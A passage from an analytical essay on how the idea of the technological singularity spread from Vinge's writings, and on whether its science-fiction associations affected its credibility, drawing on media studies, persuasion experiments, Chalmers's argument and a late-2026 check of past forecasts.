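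The share of *Times* articles that discussed AI fell in the late 1980s and reached its lowest point in 1995, two years after Vinge's essay. The association between AI and the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles, and just 40 of them mentioned AI. *Times* readers were therefore seeing little about AI when the column and the essay came out, so the newspaper is an unlikely place for many of them to have met the singularity. Pessimistic coverage probably didn't keep readers from the idea, since optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years from 1986.

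Fast and Horvitz give no figure for the singularity itself, and their method suits common subjects better than rare ones. A paragraph counted as expressing a hope or fear even if only one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. For a subject that came up only a few times a year, a handful of such mistakes could distort the trend. The search would also have missed some relevant writing. The five key sentences of Vinge's column contain none of the three search terms, so they would have been skipped even if the *Times* had printed them.

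The newspaper eventually profiled Vinge and explained the "technological singularity" in 2001. In *Vinge and the Singularity*, mindpixel recommended the article to the programmers who read the website Slashdot.

### Why the essay and the stories lasted

The freely copied essay and the reprinted stories may have lasted because people could get hold of them, while the column went out of circulation with the January 1983 issue. Hanson and Yudkowsky both cared about the history of the idea, yet both mistakenly gave a later text as Vinge's first, which supports this explanation.

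But the recollections support it more strongly for the fiction than for the essay. Finney and Yudkowsky met the idea in Vinge's books, and More had read three of them before the essay existed. No one in the table said they first met the idea in the essay. By the late 1990s, anyone explaining the singularity on a web page could link to the essay, so citations from those years overstate its part in introducing people to the idea.

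What people cite in a given year depends heavily on what they can easily find at the time. The column later became easy to find too, once its text was online, and an obituary writer quoted it in 2024.

Some writers borrowed ideas about the singularity without citing a source, and by 2000 a journalist could pick up the standard names and arguments without knowing where they had come from. In February 2000 Chris Watkins, apparently the author of a newspaper article on the singularity, told Broderick on the Extropians' list that any borrowing "certainly wasn't intentional". Broderick replied that the article repeated ideas from his own text with "eerie xeroxoid fidelity". Stross added that anyone writing about the singularity for a newsstand publication would mention Vinge and Moravec.

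### Whose memories survive

Nearly everyone quoted here took the idea seriously, and most became well known for writing about it or related subjects, but not all were convinced. In a February 2001 message that Stross answered, More described himself as "something of a Singularity skeptic" who expected a powerful swell instead of a sudden spike. Stross got emails from readers of *Accelerando* who took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". To correct them, he set out three arguments against the singularity in a 2011 essay, which Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes. Both doubters still found the subject interesting enough to discuss for years.

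The sample is also very small. Brand, Yudkowsky, Finney, More and Stross all named something other than the column. Even if a third of the people who took up the idea had met it in *Omni*, five chosen at random would all name something else about 13 per cent of the time, or (⅔)⁵. The five were not chosen at random either, since all but Brand belonged to the same mailing list and probably recommended books to one another. Their accounts show how the idea reached some of its most active promoters and critics. Someone who read the column in 1983 and found it silly would have had little reason to write about it afterwards.

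## Whether presentation changed credibility

Scientists and philosophers who ignored the singularity in the 1980s and 1990s rarely recorded why. One explanation is that the novels, the flying saucers in *Omni* and the press portraits of a group with a special handshake put them off before they reached the arguments. If so, they would have taken the same arguments more seriously in a plainer presentation.

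Two other explanations fit the same facts. Experts may have known the arguments and found them weak, since Good did not show that each improvement in a machine would lead to another, and Vinge did not show how he arrived at 2005 and 2030. Or they may have been put off by the claim itself, because a forecast of minds greater than human sounds like science fiction and has no experiments to support it, whoever makes it. Experts would have stayed silent in all three cases, so we cannot use their silence to decide which explanation is right.

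### Nanotechnology and the charge of science fiction

The closest well-documented comparison is Drexler's campaign for nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* he described a world transformed by "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004), a study of the field's language, reports that researchers often contrast science fiction with real science to keep certain work outside the field. Sociologists call this boundary work, the effort to separate science from what scientists regard as non-science.

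In 1996, Gary Stix of *Scientific American* compared Drexler's writing to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. The comparison also reflected a disagreement about method. Drexler relied on theory and computer models, while many of his critics thought good science meant experiments. They could object to his method whether or not his prose resembled a novel.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that an assembler would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in its place, and that there was not enough room for them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley was trying to dismiss Joy's warning because it threatened government funding. That is an opponent's account of his motives, and even if it is correct, his argument about room could still be sound.

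Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied Drexler and Smalley's best-known exchange, a 2003 "point–counterpoint" feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Both men used the magazine to define the field's boundaries in their own favour, but Kaplan and Radin found that the magazine also used them. The format reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two extreme positions, and the resulting controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research plans. A reader could easily conclude that Drexler had to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

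López's main finding suggests that the science-fiction label depended partly on who was speaking. He compared Drexler's book with a report from a 2001 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Both use what critics of science fiction call a "novum", a single invention from which the author derives a whole imagined world. Drexler's novum is the assembler, and the report's is the merging of nanotechnology, biology, computing and brain science. The report's contributors belonged to the mainstream of the field, but they predicted direct communication between brains, an end to poverty and a humanity linked like "a single distributed and interconnected 'brain'".

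Drexler's presentation of nanotechnology hurt his credibility among chemists, but it may have helped the field in Congress. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported that lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's potential had his molecular manufacturing in mind rather than products such as stain-proof trousers.

The comparison applies only partly to the singularity. Penrose had made a similar complaint about Moravec, but chemists had a stronger reason to attack Drexler than AI researchers had to attack Vinge. The chemists wanted money and recognition for work called "nanotechnology", and Drexler's version competed with theirs. Nobody in the 1990s was seeking grants for "the singularity", so a researcher who thought it silly could ignore it. Smalley could also argue about how atoms behave, whereas critics of the singularity had no superhuman mind to examine. Drexler's critics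 also had technical objections, so the dispute does not show how much harm the label did by itself.

### Moravec and Kurzweil as apocalyptic writers

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took the comparison with religion more seriously than the journalists had. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world and longed for a heavenly new one, which they expected to enter in purified bodies. Writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil resented the limits of the body and looked forward to a virtual world, which they expected people to enter by uploading their minds.

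The parallel fits Vinge less well. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) draws mainly on two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. It also uses "Singularity" differently from Vinge, to mean a moment when machines surpass people and uploading becomes possible at the same time. Vinge's definition does not require uploading, and his essay predicts a break in history without promising anyone salvation. It treats human extinction as a real possibility.

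Geraci did not think that religious themes had made the books less credible. He argued that themes of salvation gave them cultural authority, and he collected signs that the idea was gaining standing:

- In 2007 a report by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity and cited Kurzweil.
- In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on it.
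- More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found.
- In Geraci's own survey, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he called apocalyptic.

These examples are better evidence that people paid attention to the singularity than that they believed in it. Most contributors to the *Spectrum* report thought the singularity was impossible or very far off. Geraci recruited respondents through robots.net and other channels, so people who liked reading about robots may have been more likely to answer. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. All this evidence dates from after 2005, when Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, so it is weak evidence of what experts thought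 in 1993.

Geraci used Japan to argue that a society's religious background affects how it receives robots. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and popular writers on Japanese robotics openly discussed the religious connections. The contrast with the West makes it plausible that the story of escape from the body appealed to Western readers partly because it was familiar. But Geraci did not measure whether Japanese engineers found the singularity more or less credible than American engineers did.

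### Chalmers and the academic response

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to explain why academics had neglected the idea. He noted that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" was perhaps responsible. This is an informed guess, and it leaves open whether the claim itself or its presentation put academics off, because "speculative" can describe either.

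The neglect of Good's paper is hard to blame on presentation alone. Chalmers pointed out that few people appreciated the article at the time, even though Good was an eminent academic. Its technical setting had nothing to do with cults or flying saucers, so an association with them cannot explain why researchers took so little notice.

Chalmers gave the argument a form that philosophers would recognise. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

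1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of Chalmers's argument assumes that no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, keep intelligent systems from using their abilities to make others. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He wrote that moving from decades to centuries made the prediction "conservative rather than radical". The change improved the presentation but weakened the claim, so someone could accept Chalmers's version and reject Vinge's dates without contradiction.

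Chalmers's paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and his *The Singularity: A Reply* answers a symposium of 26 contributions. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations, and according to an abstract there, the paper encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously. The philosopher Thorstad mentions defences by Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, several volumes of essays, and support from a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers.

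This response may have had causes other than the numbered premises. Chalmers was already a leading philosopher of mind, and both computers and public interest in them had changed since 1993. He wrote the paper after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York invited him to speak, so the enthusiasts also helped get the idea into an academic journal.

Stating the argument formally also made it easier to say exactly what was wrong with it. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the IEET website that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but it assumes that people can measure intelligence and compare it across very different systems. Chalmers acknowledged that a critic could reject this assumption. This objection is more useful than calling the whole idea science fiction, because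 it identifies a premise that supporters need to defend.

### The origin of an idea and its truth

Critics still connect beliefs about superhuman AI to these early circles. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces two recent predictions of catastrophe, "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's later work on superintelligence. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces the hope of freeing the mind from the body to Moravec and Kurzweil, and sets the fear of superintelligence beside a list of predicted dates for the apocalypse. Religion News Service quotes the science writer Adam Becker as saying that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who think superintelligence will solve every problem.

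*Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on how societies should assess extreme risks, quotes a similar dismissal from *The Washington Post*. The newspaper described the danger as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it reminded them of Genesis. Cosmologists came to accept it because of measurements, including radio astronomers' detection of background radiation in the 1960s. Similarly, a superhuman machine could exist even if everyone who predicted it had hoped for eternal life.

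Critics can answer that a claim's origin still helps explain why people did not check it carefully. Someone who longs to live forever has a reason to overlook a weak step in an argument, and members of a small group who recommend the same books to one another may hear few objections. Brin and Sandberg warned the Extropians about this kind of thinking in 1998. López had a related worry about nanotechnology, that an imagined world can seem credible because its parts fit together, even though nobody has tested the invention they depend on.

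This answer is a reason to give the believers' confidence less weight, but not to count it as evidence against the idea. Suppose a group has a 90 per cent chance of promoting an idea if it is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. The group's support then multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the group is equally likely to promote the idea either way, the factor is 1 and its support is not evidence. The factor falls below 1 only if the group is more likely to promote false ideas than true ones. Critics therefore have good reason to ask outsiders to check whether each machine could design a better one, but they cannot settle that question from the history of the idea.

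Geraci wrote in his articles that the religious background of the predictions matters whether or not the predictions are accurate. In a separate essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he doubted the predictions themselves, because he thought their advocates had not adequately addressed how large a leap it was from better email or robot navigation to godlike machines.

Some experts connect the argument with science fiction. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most participants thought the dominant stories about AI came from science-fiction writers' imaginations rather than the state of the technology. One said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories", which make the danger easy to talk about but do not show that it is the greatest one. This is a reasonable caution about vivid examples, but it doesn't show that the interviewee would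 have found the argument more convincing without the stories.

### Experiments with fiction labels

Psychologists have tested whether people believe a story less when they think it is fiction. The best-known experiments are in Green and Brock (2000), *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, where "transportation" means becoming absorbed in a story.

In the first three experiments, students read an account of a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping mall. Some were told that it was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. They then answered questions about things the story only implied, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients need supervision when they go out. The fourth experiment used a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe, followed by questions about loyalty and friendship.

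| Experiment | Students | Labels | Effect of the label on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Newspaper report or short story | None detected |
| 2 | 69 | The same | None detected |
| 3 | 274 | The same, or a doctor's dream | None detected |
| 4 | 258, including controls | Historical account or short story | None detected |

Many students in the first three experiments could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was fact or fiction. When Green and Brock looked only at those who could, the results were inconsistent. In the first experiment, the fiction readers thought violence was more common. In the second, the newspaper readers agreed more strongly that "crime doesn't pay", by 51 points to 39 on a 60-point scale. In the fourth experiment, students had to identify the label before reading. Only 1 of the 84 fiction readers and 10 of the 81 others misidentified it afterwards, and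 the two groups' beliefs still did not detectably differ.

Labels may still have had an effect that the experiments were too small to detect reliably. In the fourth experiment, people who read the story scored an average of 4.75 on a seven-point scale of agreement with its values, compared with 4.50 for people who had not read it. The difference is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If a fiction label halved the story's influence, the two groups of readers would differ by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. With some 80 readers in each group, the experiment had roughly a one in four chance of detecting that difference. An 80 per cent chance would require about 400 readers per group.

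Other studies suggest that fiction can persuade. Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, gave 186 people either a story labelled as non-fiction, fiction or fake, or an unrelated story for comparison. The labelled story influenced beliefs under all three labels. People who enjoyed thinking hard distinguished more sharply between non-fiction and fake, so experts may not respond like the average reader. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* combined 37 tests with 7,376 participants and found a small correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs consistent with it. Its results on whether fiction persuades less than fact were mixed.

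These findings apply most directly to Vinge's novels. They make it plausible that *Marooned in Realtime* could influence readers who knew it was invented, as Finney's and Brand's recollections suggest. They apply less well to a researcher judging the 1993 essay, because the experiments used realistic stories about crime and loyalty, not technical forecasts. Deeply absorbed readers marked about four "false notes" in the murder story, while less absorbed readers marked more than ten. An expert reading an essay to find its mistakes is unlikely to be deeply absorbed. The studies also didn't compare how readers judged the same argument with and without a hint that its supporters were a cult.

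### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) used claims closer to the singularity. Its three online experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, compared people who saw no headlines with people who saw five headlines and opening passages about AI. Some were about threats to human existence, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about benefits.

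Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such disasters. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. People still thought immediate harms were more likely, and the headlines did not consistently make them less worried about those harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third.

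Press coverage can therefore change what people think AI might do, at least slightly and for a short time. But the experiments did not test whether a warning loses credibility when it looks like science fiction. They varied the subject of the headlines, and Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all of them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

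Hoes's published paper refers to "existential risk", but in a less formal post announcing it she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". A commentator in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepted the finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". Nobody in this exchange measured whether the phrase made readers take the danger less seriously.

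Advocates have also tested different messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,063 people, reports that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. This may help campaigners win public support, but messages about unemployment and extinction make different claims, and a person may find the claim about extinction credible and still prefer not to think about it.

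The participants in the AI studies answered after ChatGPT was released, so many had probably used or read about a program that could converse fluently on almost any subject. No such program existed in 1983 or 1993. The experiments on stories apply somewhat better to that period, because absorption in a novel probably worked much the same way then. Neither kind of study shows how a computer scientist in 1993 would have reacted to Vinge's essay if it had had a different author and appeared alongside different pieces.

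### Vinge's dates in late 2026

Credible forecasts can be inaccurate. Most contributors to the 2008 *Spectrum* report had the credentials that many Extropians lacked, and according to Geraci, almost all of them thought that a computer equal to the brain was centuries away. Less than two decades later, that estimate looks much too cautious, although computers still do not match people at everything. Some of the dates the enthusiasts predicted have also proved wrong.

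| Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine probably within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | Missed in March 2023 |
| Vinge, 1993: surprising if it came before 2005 | Right |
| Vinge, 1993: surprising if it came after 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, later version of the 1996 essay: a singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
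| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2030 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010: surprising if human-level AI came within three decades | Open |

Vinge's two statements in 1993 did not quite agree, since thirty years from March 1993 ended in March 2023, while his wider range ran to 2030. Readers who remember only the wider range put his deadline about seven years later than the thirty-year limit.

The evidence for the wider range is much stronger than it was two years ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that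 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

If that pace continued until the end of 2030, there would be nearly fourteen more doublings, and the tasks would take a person well over a century of full-time work. This calculation shows how fast the trend is, but like Vinge's use of the hardware curve, it assumes that the doublings will continue, which nothing guarantees. The measure also covers mainly software tasks and cannot show whether a computer is "awake", the word Vinge used for the first of his four routes.

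Part of the process Good described has begun, because AI now helps to develop AI. In a post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. If the AI-led work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since people also use AI for the work they lead themselves. But Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can take over the design of their successors, and they have not yet done so.

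Nobody has built what Good defined as an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, and the event Vinge called the singularity has not happened. People still make forecasts about AI and check them against results, so the limit on prediction that gave the singularity its name remains untested.
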